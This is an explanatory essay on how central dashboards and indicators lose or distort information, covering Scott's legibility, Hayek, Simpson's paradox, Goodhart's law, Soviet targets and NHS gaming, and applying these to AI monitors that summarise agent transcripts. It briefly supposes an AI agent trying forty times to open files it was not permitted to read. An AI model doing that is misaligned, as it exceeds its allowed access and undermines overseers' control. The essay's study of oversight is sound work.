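# What central monitoring dashboards hide, and the risks of letting AI summarise what overseers see

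## What does it mean to make a system legible, and why do overseers need it?

Central monitoring means running a large system from records collected in one place. Tax offices, health ministries, factory owners and companies that operate AI systems do this because they can't watch everything they are responsible for. An *overseer* is a person or body that must judge and steer a system it cannot observe directly. Most overseers work from a *dashboard*, which is any regular central display of indicators or summaries, on paper or on a screen. An *indicator* is a recorded quantity or rating used as a proxy for something the overseer cares about, such as waiting times for the quality of a hospital.

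The wish for such a display long predates screens. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban, a military engineer, proposed an annual census to Louis XIV so that the king could review "in an hour's time the present and past condition of a great realm" without leaving his office. Somebody first had to make the realm countable. The political scientist James C. Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, called this quality *legibility*. A system is legible to the degree that somebody has simplified and recorded it so that a person at a distance can read and manage it.

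In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott illustrates the idea with a small road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, because it goes to Guilford. People in Guilford call it the Durham Road, a name that several neighbouring towns also use for their own roads to Durham. Residents know which road is meant, but an ambulance dispatcher would be confused, so the state calls it Route 77. The number gives residents less information than the local names do, but it identifies the road unambiguously, which is all a stranger needs.

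### The forest and the timber tables

Scott's best-known case is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, the treasuries of Prussia and Saxony wanted a dependable income from their forests, and officials had begun to worry about a wood shortage. The usual method was to divide a forest into equal plots, one for each year a tree takes to grow, and cut one plot a year. But maps were poor and the valuable trees were unevenly distributed, so nobody could plan a budget around the yield.

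Johann Gottlieb Beckmann counted the trees in a sample plot so that he could estimate the whole forest. His assistants walked across the plot side by side, each carrying a box of nails in five colours, one for each size class of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant had started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftovers gave an inventory of the plot. Mathematicians then used the geometry of the cone to calculate the saleable wood in a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each class, and checked their figures against real trees. This work produced tables by size and age. With these and some field tests, a forester could estimate a forest's stock, growth and yield largely from an office.

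The tables left out leaves that fed cattle, bark used in medicines, the grazing and firewood on which peasants depended, and all fungi, insects and birds. Scott accepts that any analysis leaves things out. He focuses on the next step, when foresters rebuilt the forest to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted whole tracts at the same time in straight rows. They had first brought in Norway spruce to restore overused mixed woods, but the first crop made so much money that few went back to mixed planting. Crews with little training could work the new forest by written rules, and merchants got logs of uniform size. Foresters in France, the United States and British India adopted the German model.

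Peasants lost their grazing and firewood straight away. The damage to the timber took far longer to appear, because a spruce crop can need eighty years to mature. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss at 20 to 30 percent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. On Scott's account, the first generation drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Clearing dead wood and litter had reduced the animals and insects that renew such soil. A stand of identical trees was also vulnerable to storms and pests.

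Later forestry research gives a milder picture. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's review, *Evidence of productivity changes*, dates the first serious evidence of decline to Germany in the 1920s and reports that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. By about 2000, European forests were generally growing faster than they had fifty years earlier. In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, the forester Julian Evans attributes much of the Saxon trouble to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. He also measured three successive crops of pine in an intensive monoculture in Swaziland and found no decline on 86 percent of the forest. In South Australia, by contrast, the second crop of pine yielded about 30 percent less than the first, until foresters learned to conserve organic matter and control weeds.

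Monoculture alone, then, does not seem to ruin a forest. The clearest losses came where managers neglected the soil or the suitability of the site, and a table of timber volumes recorded neither. That leaves most of Scott's point about records standing, though Plochmann's figure looks like a poor guide to German forests as a whole. It also cuts the other way: researchers could settle the question only where somebody had kept measurements of the same plots from one crop to the next, and few had. (Germany's spruce stock did fall by 17 percent between 2012 and 2022, as Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports, but the article blames climate change, and the stock of pine rose in the same decade.)

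### Local knowledge, and when simplification turns into disaster

*Local knowledge* is knowledge that people on the spot gain from practice and that rarely gets recorded. Scott calls it *metis*, a Greek word for practical cunning. Much of his evidence comes from old units of measurement. Irish tenants spoke of a "farm of one cow", from which a family could judge, better than from an acreage, whether it could live there. French villagers measured a field in days of work, so a steep and stony plot counted as larger than a flat one of the same area. Such measures could not be totalled across a kingdom. Even a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. Local measures were not neutral either, since lords, merchants and peasants fought over the size of the units in which they paid and collected dues.

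Simplified records are ordinary tools of government, and most of them do no great harm. Scott argues that full-scale disaster needs four conditions together:

1. The state has imposed an administrative order on nature and society, of the kind that the timber tables and uniform measures provided.
2. Its planners hold what he calls a high-modernist ideology, an excessive confidence that scientific and technical knowledge entitles them to redesign social life.
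3. The state is authoritarian, and willing and able to force the design through.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or economic collapse.

Tanzania between 1973 and 1976 came close to meeting all four conditions. Julius Nyerere's government moved some five million farmers and their families into new villages, where officials could more easily provide schools and clinics and collect taxes. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999), a review of Scott's book, lists the results: poor soils, cholera, livestock disease, and fields too far from the houses to guard against pests. The harm would have been worse if the state had been stronger and if farmers had not fled, smuggled and stalled. The third and fourth conditions are therefore partly about information, because when people can't refuse a plan, the overseer loses a signal that something is wrong with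 it.

DeLong's main complaint in the review is that Scott largely overlooks Friedrich Hayek, the economist who had argued decades earlier that such dispersed knowledge cannot be gathered at the centre. He also questions Scott's choice of cases, suggesting that he could have opened with England's agricultural revolution, in which farmers learned through systematic experiment how to rotate crops and feed the soil. Because Scott selected failures, readers can learn from his book how simplification goes wrong, but not how often.

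### What overseers can do with a legible system

A state that lacks clear information about its territory still taxes it, but does so badly. In seventeenth-century France, as Scott recounts, many communities often did not pay the main land tax at all, and none paid more than a third of its assessment. The crown made up the difference with forced loans, the sale of offices and, worst of all, the quartering of troops, which often ruined the towns that housed them. A register of who owned what would have been intrusive, but it would probably also have spared people some of these burdens.

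Public health depends even more clearly on records. Scott himself credits a network of sample hospitals run by the US Centers for Disease Control with first identifying Legionnaires' disease and toxic shock syndrome. No single doctor sees enough cases to notice a new illness, so only somebody who combines the reports can find it. In *Socializing Data*, the economist Diane Coyle (2022) argues that governments could have done much more to address unequal health outcomes in the COVID-19 pandemic if they had linked data on people's health, work, ethnicity and housing. Private life now relies on official identifiers too. In the Cato Unbound debate collected in *About this Issue*, the economist Donald Boudreaux points out that Americans can borrow from strangers partly because lenders can use a Social Security number to check whether someone pays their debts.

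DeLong raises the most serious objection to Scott in this debate, because it concerns the people Scott most wants to protect. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away soldiers the state had trained and paid, and using them on their own estates. One of these landlords was Flavius Apion, who at one time also headed Justinian's bureaucracy. A tenant named Anoup, whose cattle had died and who had fallen into debt, wrote to Apion begging for mercy and called himself a slave, though legally he was not one. The emperor's inability to see into the estates did not make Anoup any freer. DeLong concludes that a state to which society is illegible "cannot help curb roving bandits or local notables". He grants that a state that sees its society clearly can turn on its own citizens.

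Scott conceded some of this in his reply. He wrote that he does not defend all local knowledge and practice, since they may well include oppression, and that legibility is a capacity whose worth depends on the purpose it serves. His own book includes a grim example, a map of where Amsterdam's Jews lived, which the city's statistics office drew up in May 1941 under German occupation. The concession leaves his main argument intact, because he had never claimed that simplification is enough to cause disaster. But it does rule out the simple reading of Scott as saying that bad records should be remedied by keeping none.

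### From event to decision

The chain from an event to an overseer's decision has six links. Something happens (the event); someone on the spot writes it down (the local record); an office passes the record on (the report upward); another office combines many reports (aggregation); the result goes onto a dashboard (display); and the overseer acts on it (decision). The table shows each link for the German forest.

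| Link | In the forest | What can go wrong | Where AI can sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Trees grow, peasants gather wood | Indicator gaming: people change what they do to suit the measure | An AI system does the work that the overseer must judge |
| Local record | Assistants tag trees with nails | Gaps in coverage; upstream distortion through false entries | A model takes notes, fills in forms or labels cases |
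| Report upward | The forester sends in an inventory | Upstream distortion through slanted or withheld reports | A model drafts the report |
| Aggregation | Tables turn sample plots into a forest | Aggregation loss | A model sorts and condenses thousands of reports |
| Display | The treasury sees one figure, the annual yield | Further aggregation loss, as most indicators drop out | A model writes the briefing or answers the overseer's questions |
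| Decision | Foresters cut, and replant with spruce | The overseer treats the record as the whole system | A model recommends an action or takes it |

*Coverage* is the share of the system that is monitored. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) discusses an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook. In March 2021, employees there noted that their ability to detect vaccine-hesitant comments was "bad in English, and basically non-existent elsewhere". A chart of detected comments would have shown almost none in other languages, however many there were.

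*Upstream distortion* is false or slanted reporting that occurs before information reaches the centre. An official who knows nothing about a district has to rely on a local guide, who may have reasons to mislead. *Aggregation loss* occurs when combining many observations removes information that mattered to a decision. Scott gives the example of a farmer whose plot yields anywhere from four to seven baskets of rice. A ten-year average of 5.6 baskets is correct but useless to someone who needs to know how small the harvest will be in a bad year.

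*Indicator gaming* means improving an indicator without improving what it stands for. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside and which tracked house size well. According to Scott's Cato Unbound essay, peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for generations. The tax changed the houses as well as the record of them, so gaming belongs at the start of the chain.

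AI can now take part at every link in the reporting chain. Legibility is *AI-mediated* when AI models write, select, summarise or interpret the reports an overseer relies on. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, a June 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, describes people using AI to write long emails that another AI then summarises. It warns that the outcome may be legible to somebody or something but "not to the person who actually is in charge". The essay argues from examples and does not measure how much information is lost at any link. More hopeful writers expect AI to convey local knowledge that statistics never could.

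The system being overseen may itself consist of AI. A company might run thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each session leaves a *transcript*, a record of the inputs, outputs, actions and, where kept, written reasoning. Staff could not read them all, so the company uses an *AI monitor*, a model that reads other AI systems' records and flags or summarises what it finds. If managers see only a weekly count of flagged transcripts, no person has looked at anything between the agents' actions and that count.

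## What disappears when many observations become one figure?

Suppose the weekly count of flagged transcripts is 40. Forty agents may each have made a small slip, or one agent may have tried forty times to open files it had no permission to read. Managers see the same number in both cases. All summaries give the same reading for many different situations. Some loss of detail is necessary, since a display with a separate reading for every possible situation would be as hard to survey as the system itself. The loss becomes a problem when situations with the same reading call for different decisions. Forty small slips might call for clearer instructions, while one agent's repeated attempts to open restricted files might call for shutting it down.

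Aggregation loss harms a decision when two states of the monitored system have different best actions but produce the same display. The overseer will then choose wrongly in at least one of those states, however carefully they read the display.

A figure can pass this test for one decision and fail it for another. Scott's average of 5.6 baskets of rice is good enough for a trader buying ten years of harvests in advance, but not for a family deciding how much to store. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, give an example from public benefits. An AI system that catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people can have the same excellent fraud figures on a dashboard as one that catches just as much fraud without wrongly cutting anyone off.

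### Sufficiency, and what later analysis can't restore

Statisticians have a related and stricter idea, *sufficiency*. A summary *T* of some data *X* is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if, once somebody knows *T*, the rest of the data can teach them nothing more about θ:

P(*X* | *T*, θ) = P(*X* | *T*)

If an agent fails each task independently with the same unknown probability, the number of tasks and the number of failures are sufficient for estimating that probability, and the order of the failures is irrelevant. But if failures come in runs after each software update, the order matters and the two numbers are no longer sufficient. Whether a summary is sufficient therefore depends on assumptions about the system, which nobody can check without going back to the records.

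The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, sets a limit on what anyone can do without going back. Let *W* be the state of the world, *R* the records of it, and *D* a display that somebody makes from the records alone. Then:

I(*W*; *D*) ≤ I(*W*; *R*)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the records cannot add information about the world that the records lacked. The two sides are equal only when the display is sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information the records hold about the world. This limit applies to a clerk, a spreadsheet and an AI model, though AI-written summaries can also fail in ways specific to AI.

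The theorem means that no later step in the chain can recover what an earlier one discarded. If the regional office discards the order of the failures, nobody at headquarters can work it out from the totals. The theorem stops applying once an analyst brings in a second source, even a phone call to the site. It also measures the information present, which may be far more than a person can use. Ten thousand transcripts contain more information than a one-page summary of them, but a manager with a free hour will probably learn more from the summary.

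### When every group gets worse and the total improves

An overall figure can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose a company sorts its agents' tasks into easy and hard and compares two quarters.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, share of total | 60% | 90% |
| Easy tasks, failure rate | 1% | 1.5% |
| Hard tasks, share of total | 40% | 10% |
| Hard tasks, failure rate | 10% | 12% |
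| Overall failure rate | 4.6% | 2.55% |

The overall failure rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6% in the first quarter and 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.55% in the second. A manager who sees only the bottom row would think the agents had improved, although they now fail more often on both kinds of task. The overall rate fell because it is a weighted average, and hard tasks, which fail more often, went from 40 to 10 percent of the total. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

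Holding the task mix fixed separates the two effects. With the old mix, the new failure rates would give an overall rate of 0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 12% = 5.7%. Worse performance therefore added 1.1 percentage points, and the easier mix subtracted 3.15. The company should use 2.55% to work out how many people it needs to clean up after failures, but it should use the separate rates, or 5.7%, to decide whether to keep the agent's latest version.

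Breaking the total down by group only partly solves this problem, because somebody has to decide which tasks count as hard. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 tasks in the first quarter are hard, and 400 of those fail. If a manager relabels 3,000 of the milder hard tasks as easy, including 280 that failed, the failure rate rises from 10 to 12 percent on hard tasks and from 1 to about 3.8 percent on easy ones. The agents have done nothing differently, and the overall rate is still 4.6 percent.

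The share of US government AI uses labelled "high-impact" depends on both the total number of uses and the definition of the label. Federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611 active or planned uses. Agencies must label a use "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the number of such uses rose from 351 in 2024 to 445 in 2025, but their share fell from 16.5 percent to 12.3 percent because the rest of the list grew faster. On its own, the falling share looks like a retreat from sensitive work. The 2024 label was also broader, covering tools that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Among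 the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost the label and eight gained it.

### Concentrated failures and coloured lights

If fifty benefit offices with equal caseloads have an average error rate of 2 percent, every office might be at 2 percent. Or forty-nine might be at 1 percent and the last at 51 percent, so that more than half of its claimants get a wrong decision. Better training for everybody might help in the first case, but in the second an inspector should visit that one office the same day. Displaying one more number, the worst office's error rate, next to the average would distinguish the two cases.

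One unit can also dominate a total even when nothing has failed. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reports that NASA added so many entries in 2025 that science became the most common category in the federal inventory. Someone reading only the category totals might conclude that agencies across the government had turned to AI for science. Even the overall growth is uncertain. Brookings puts it at 69 percent, but Sidhu and Merluzzi give a 2024 total of 1,757, which would mean the list more than doubled. FedScoop also notes that some of the yearly change in these inventories comes from better reporting.

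Many dashboards also turn each number into a colour. Suppose a failure rate below 2 percent is green, 2 to 5 percent is amber, and anything above 5 percent is red. A unit that goes from 2.1 to 4.9 percent stays amber even though its failure rate has more than doubled, while one that goes from 4.9 to 5.1 percent turns red after barely changing. An overseer watching only the colours will therefore miss a steady rise in failures until it crosses a threshold, and may then mistake it for a sudden one.

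Showing a reading as a colour is harmless when the colour changes at the point where the decision changes. If a safety rule requires an operator to stop a machine at a certain temperature, a warning light that comes on at that temperature gives the operator all the information they need for that decision. The light is little help to the engineer who schedules maintenance, because the engineer needs to know how fast the temperature is rising.

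### Hayek's objection, and the case for averaging

Friedrich Hayek, the economist whom DeLong accused Scott of overlooking, used this kind of loss to argue against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues that nobody ever has the data that textbooks take as given when they pose the economic problem, which are all available resources and everybody's preferences. Mathematicians can state the conditions for the best allocation, but finding it requires those data. One shipper knows of a half-empty steamer and a foreman knows of an idle machine, but no one person knows all such facts, and many of them will be out of date next week.

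In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek argues that a planning office would have to rely on statistics, and that compiling them means ignoring minor differences. The compilers must count as one resource items that differ in "location, quality, and other particulars", even though those differences may matter greatly for the specific decision. A national total for coal, for example, adds coal at the mine to coal at the foundry gate, but a foundry manager whose furnace will run out of coal tonight can use only the coal at the gate. Hayek concluded that the people who know the particulars should make the decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

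A price leaves out far more than any table of statistics, and Hayek admired it for that reason. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises. The cause might be the loss of a source of supply or a new use for the metal, but most people who buy tin don't need to know which, because they should use less of it in either case. For that decision, the price comes close to passing the test for a harmless summary. It would fail for an official deciding whether to send rescuers to a mine, who would need to know the cause.

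Defenders of statistics reasonably reply that much of the detail an average discards is noise. Take a clinic that treats 20 patients a month, each with a 5 percent chance of a complication. If its care stays the same, it will have no complications in about 36 percent of months and three or more in about 8 percent. In a network of a hundred such clinics, seven or eight will reach three in a typical month by chance alone, and an overseer who sent inspectors to each of them would be investigating random variation. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, so pooling all hundred clinics cuts it to a tenth of a single clinic's. The pooled rate will usually lie between 4 and 6 percent, and a real rise to 8 percent would stand out in the first month.

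For many decisions, a total or an average is enough. A health ministry ordering vaccine for next year needs to know how many people will want it, and an insurer setting a premium needs to know the average claim. A file on every patient would not improve either decision.

Hayek anticipated part of this reply. He thought economists neglect small changes partly because aggregates show "greater stability than the movements of the detail", a phrase quoted in Athenarium's *Knowledge, organisation and (de-)centralisation*. He attributed this stability to the new arrangements people make every day to keep goods flowing, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", and not to accidents cancelling out in large numbers. If he is right, a steady total depends partly on people acting on local knowledge. A planner who concluded from the steady total that their adjustments were unnecessary, and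 forbade them, might soon make the total unstable.

The statistical reply and Hayek's argument are compatible because they apply to decisions made at different levels. A ministry can use a national total to order vaccine and let each clinic set its own opening hours, but it runs into difficulty when it uses the same total to set those hours itself. The argument from noise is also limited, because averaging removes only independent errors. If all hundred clinics leave the same kind of complication off the form, pooling their reports gives a very precise but incorrect figure.

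### What nobody recorded

A complication that nobody records is a gap in coverage rather than aggregation loss. An overseer can recover a detail that a summary drops by going back to the records. But the records contain no information about an unrecorded complication, and by the data processing inequality, no analysis of those records alone can supply any. The overseer needs new observations even to estimate how much the monitoring missed.

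The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs US border control, immigration enforcement and airport security, keeps one of the most closely watched federal AI inventories. Brookings counts about 86 entries, or 36 percent, that support law enforcement. The inventory has several kinds of gaps.

Some omissions are deliberate. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2026) exempts AI in national security systems and the intelligence agencies, and AI for basic or applied research. DHS describes its list as covering "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, and DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary* repeats the phrase. A careful reader can allow for these exclusions, at least roughly, because the rules are public.

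DHS left other uses out without formal justification. Its inspector general found 66 such uses, which were on the department's internal inventory but not its public one, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Part of that gap may since have closed, because DHS (2024) announced that it had reviewed its undisclosed uses again and that every use subject to the reporting rules of the time was now public. But Seldon's *DHS Advances AI Governance but Gaps in Oversight and Compliance Remain* reports that the inspector general also found the department had no formal process for checking its AI data. Unchecked lists can also include uses that don't belong. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, looked at the two cybersecurity entries on an earlier DHS list and found that one was not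 AI.

Public lists can also lag behind actual use. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a translation tool that immigration officers use in interviews. It went into service in June 2025, but the public list showed it as not yet deployed for about another year. The FBI, part of the Justice Department, had 139 approved AI uses in 2026 but only 50 on its public list, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The bureau says that further approvals will appear in the next annual inventory. That may be true of all the other 89, but until then readers can't find out about them from the public list.

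An inventory can also list a tool but omit important facts about it. GAO concluded in February 2026 that the DHS inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. As EconoTimes explains, GAO and the later critics were partly addressing different questions: GAO checked for required information, while the critics asked whether the public could judge the risks of a particular system.

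Mobile Fortify shows how much those two standards can differ. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses this app to identify people by their faces, fingerprints or identity documents. Under monitoring for harm to privacy or civil rights, the app's entry reads "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry includes no results from that monitoring and no error rate, so it could be the same whether the app misidentifies people every day or almost never. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the systems that do the matching, and ICE states that it does not test or evaluate those models.

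DHS did revise its list during the year, but months after the budget office's deadline. Outsiders learned that the translation tool had been disclosed late only because the update included its start date. In the same update, CBP reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as below the high-impact threshold, without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. Budget office rules require less information about tools in that category. Readers of the new list can't tell whether CBP ever assessed the tool's risks.

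## Why do indicators fail once people are judged by them?

If a rule requires less paperwork for one label, an agency has a reason to prefer that label, whether or not that reason influenced CBP's decision on the identity tool. People face similar pressure to report favourable figures whenever their pay, jobs or reputations depend on an indicator.

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody tries to use it as a means of control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). This is now called *Goodhart's law*. People change their conduct when they know that somebody will use the resulting data to control them. In the 1980s the British government tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) treats the failure of that policy as the standard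 example. The popular version of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern, writing in 1997.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in 1976, now known as *Campbell's law*. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law describes how the number stops being informative, and Campbell added that the underlying activity may also get worse. One of his examples was schooling, where teaching to a test makes the test a poor measure and harms the teaching.

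### When nobody has cheated

An indicator can mislead even if everyone reports honestly and nobody changes their behaviour. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The hospital examples here are illustrations.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The indicator differs from the goal, and choosing high scores also selects for the difference | The top hospital in a league table is partly lucky |
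| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | Short stays usually indicate good care, but the very shortest mean that patients went home too soon |
| Causal | The indicator and the goal go together, but neither causes the other | Well-run hospitals keep tidy files, so a manager orders every hospital to tidy its files |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the indicator | Staff alter the recorded waiting times |

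A small calculation shows how large the regressional effect can be. Let *Q* be a hospital's true quality and *E* the error in measuring it, so that its score is *S* = *Q* + *E*. Suppose the two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance σ². Then:

E[*Q* | *S* = *s*] = σ² / (σ² + σ²) × *s* = *s*/2

A hospital's expected quality is half its score. Quality and error have identical distributions, so a high score is as likely to come from one as from the other.

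If a hundred such hospitals appear in a league table, and true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the top score will average about 3.5, but the expected quality of that hospital is only about 1.8. Next year its score will probably be near 1.8 too, because the random error will be different, and an overseer who gave it an award may conclude that success has made it complacent. The bottom hospital will seem to recover by about as much, which will make dismissing its manager look effective.

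*Embedded Agency* describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because an overseer who knows the variances can apply the formula. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but the ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. If a small hospital's error has three times the variance of its quality, its expected quality is a quarter of its score. A small hospital scoring 3 then has an expected quality of 0.75, while a large one scoring 2, whose score is still halved, has an expected quality of 1.

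This case is fairly mild because, with a normal distribution, a higher score always means higher expected quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, make these failures more likely. For example, if most hospitals record waiting times accurately but one in a thousand has a badly faulty clock, someone who picks the best few from a very long list will mostly pick hospitals with faulty clocks.

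All of this can happen without intent, so statistical corrections and better instruments are the right remedies. They help much less when people respond to the measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* recounts that when the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The count of tails was accurate, so counting more carefully would not have helped.

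### How a reward pulls effort away from other work

Honest people can game an indicator too. A conscientious teacher whose pay depends on exam results may spend more time on exam technique and less on everything else. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, built the standard economic model of this behaviour.

In earlier theory, pay rewarded effort and allocated risk. Workers who dislike risk have to be compensated if their pay depends partly on luck, so employers should offer weaker bonuses where measurement is noisy. But many employers pay fixed wages even where they have good, objective measures of output. Holmström and Milgrom explained this with a model in which the worker has more than one task.

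A simplified version shows the steps. A teacher puts effort *t₁* into exam preparation, which the school can measure, and *t₂* into encouraging curiosity, which it can't. She enjoys both, and gets a satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of either. The school adds a bonus *b* for each unit of exam preparation. Her effort costs her ½*t₁*² + ½*t₂*² + ½*t₁t₂*, where the last term means that work on one task makes the other more tiring. She increases each kind of effort until another unit would cost her as much as it brings:

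1 + *b* = *t₁* + ½*t₂*

1 = *t₂* + ½*t₁*

Solving the two equations gives *t₁* = (2 + 4*b*)/3 and *t₂* = (2 − 2*b*)/3. A larger bonus therefore increases exam preparation and reduces her encouragement of curiosity, even though the school has not changed her reasons for encouraging it. Suppose pupils need both, so that the value of her teaching is *t₁* × *t₂*.

| Bonus | Exam preparation | Encouraging curiosity | Total effort | Value of teaching |
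|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The small bonus helps a little. The large one increases her total effort by half but destroys the value of her work. A dashboard that displayed only exam preparation would show that preparation had tripled. If the two tasks compete completely for her attention, even a tiny bonus moves all her effort to the measured one, and a fixed wage may be the school's best choice. The school could also divide the job, giving the measurable work to one person and the rest to another.

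This result assumes that the tasks compete. If exam preparation made the other work easier, the last term in the cost would be negative, and a bonus for one task would increase effort on both. So the model implies not that targets always do harm, but that an overseer needs to know what else staff do with their time and how the measured work affects it. Adding indicators is only a partial answer. As Bevan and Hood summarise the model, neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones removes the distortion. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described moving from models focused narrowly on performance pay to ones in which firms also rely heavily on non-financial instruments.

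### Soviet success indicators

Soviet factory managers' bonuses and careers depended on meeting the plan's targets for a few measured quantities. The economist Alec Nove gathered much of the evidence on the results in a 1958 article on "success indicators", the measures planners used to judge a factory. Joseph Berliner had published a book the year before that drew on interviews with former managers.

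When Soviet planners set targets in tonnes, factories had a reason to make heavy goods. They rolled sheet metal thicker than customers needed, and in 1959 the country's leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained in public that they made chandeliers as heavy as possible. Targets for gross value discouraged savings on materials, because gross value included the cost of materials. A factory that found a cheaper material saved the country money but reported less output.

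The most famous example, a nail factory that met its weight target by making a single gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Later retellings often present the factory as real, and some add that it switched to useless tiny nails when planners began counting them. The cartoon exaggerated a complaint that officials such as Khrushchev were making seriously, but it is not evidence of what any factory did.

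Planners also tended to base next year's target on this year's output, a practice called the *ratchet*. Suppose a factory has a target of 100 tonnes and could make 125. If it makes 125, the manager collects a bonus, but next year's target may be 125, and one broken machine would then lose the factory its bonus. If it makes 105, it keeps 20 tonnes of capacity in reserve. Bevan and Hood quote Nove's remark that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Planners use this year's output to judge what the factory can make, which gives the manager a reason to hide the other 20 tonnes from them.

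A single target for every factory would remove that reason but introduce a *threshold effect*. Factories below the target try to reach it, while those above it can let their performance slip. As Bevan and Hood point out, basing each factory's target on its own past performance reduces the threshold effect and makes the ratchet worse. Checking by superiors was a weak safeguard, because the bodies that supervised factories were interested in the same indicators and sometimes encouraged the gaming. (Some managers also falsified their accounts outright.)

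Press complaints and managers' recollections are good evidence that these practices existed and were familiar, but they can't show what share of output was affected. Bevan and Hood also credit Soviet targets with real results between the 1930s and the 1960s, when the country industrialised and rebuilt after the war. That fits the multitask model, because strong rewards for tonnage can work tolerably well while a country mainly needs more steel and work badly once it needs steel of the right quality and thickness.

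### Targets in the English health service

England later tried a milder version under much closer observation. From 2001 the government gave each National Health Service (NHS) organisation, or *trust*, a published annual star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of trusts that did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. Critics called the system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt it.

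Reported performance improved quickly. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some trusts managed only 40 percent in 1999–2000, but by 2002–03 even the worst reached nearly 70 percent. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004.

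Bevan and Hood report that a health inspectorate found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. On a graph of accurately recorded response times, the number of calls would decline unevenly on either side of the limit, but some trusts' graphs had a spike just before eight minutes and a gap just after it. The definition of a life-threatening call was also so loose that one trust put fewer than 10 percent of its emergencies in that category and another put more than 50 percent.

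Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. To meet a limit on how long patients could wait for a bed, staff moved trolleys into hallways and reclassified them as beds.

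The worst documented harm occurred in work that had no target. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. According to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Because the new appointments were real, an audit of the waiting-time data would have found nothing wrong.

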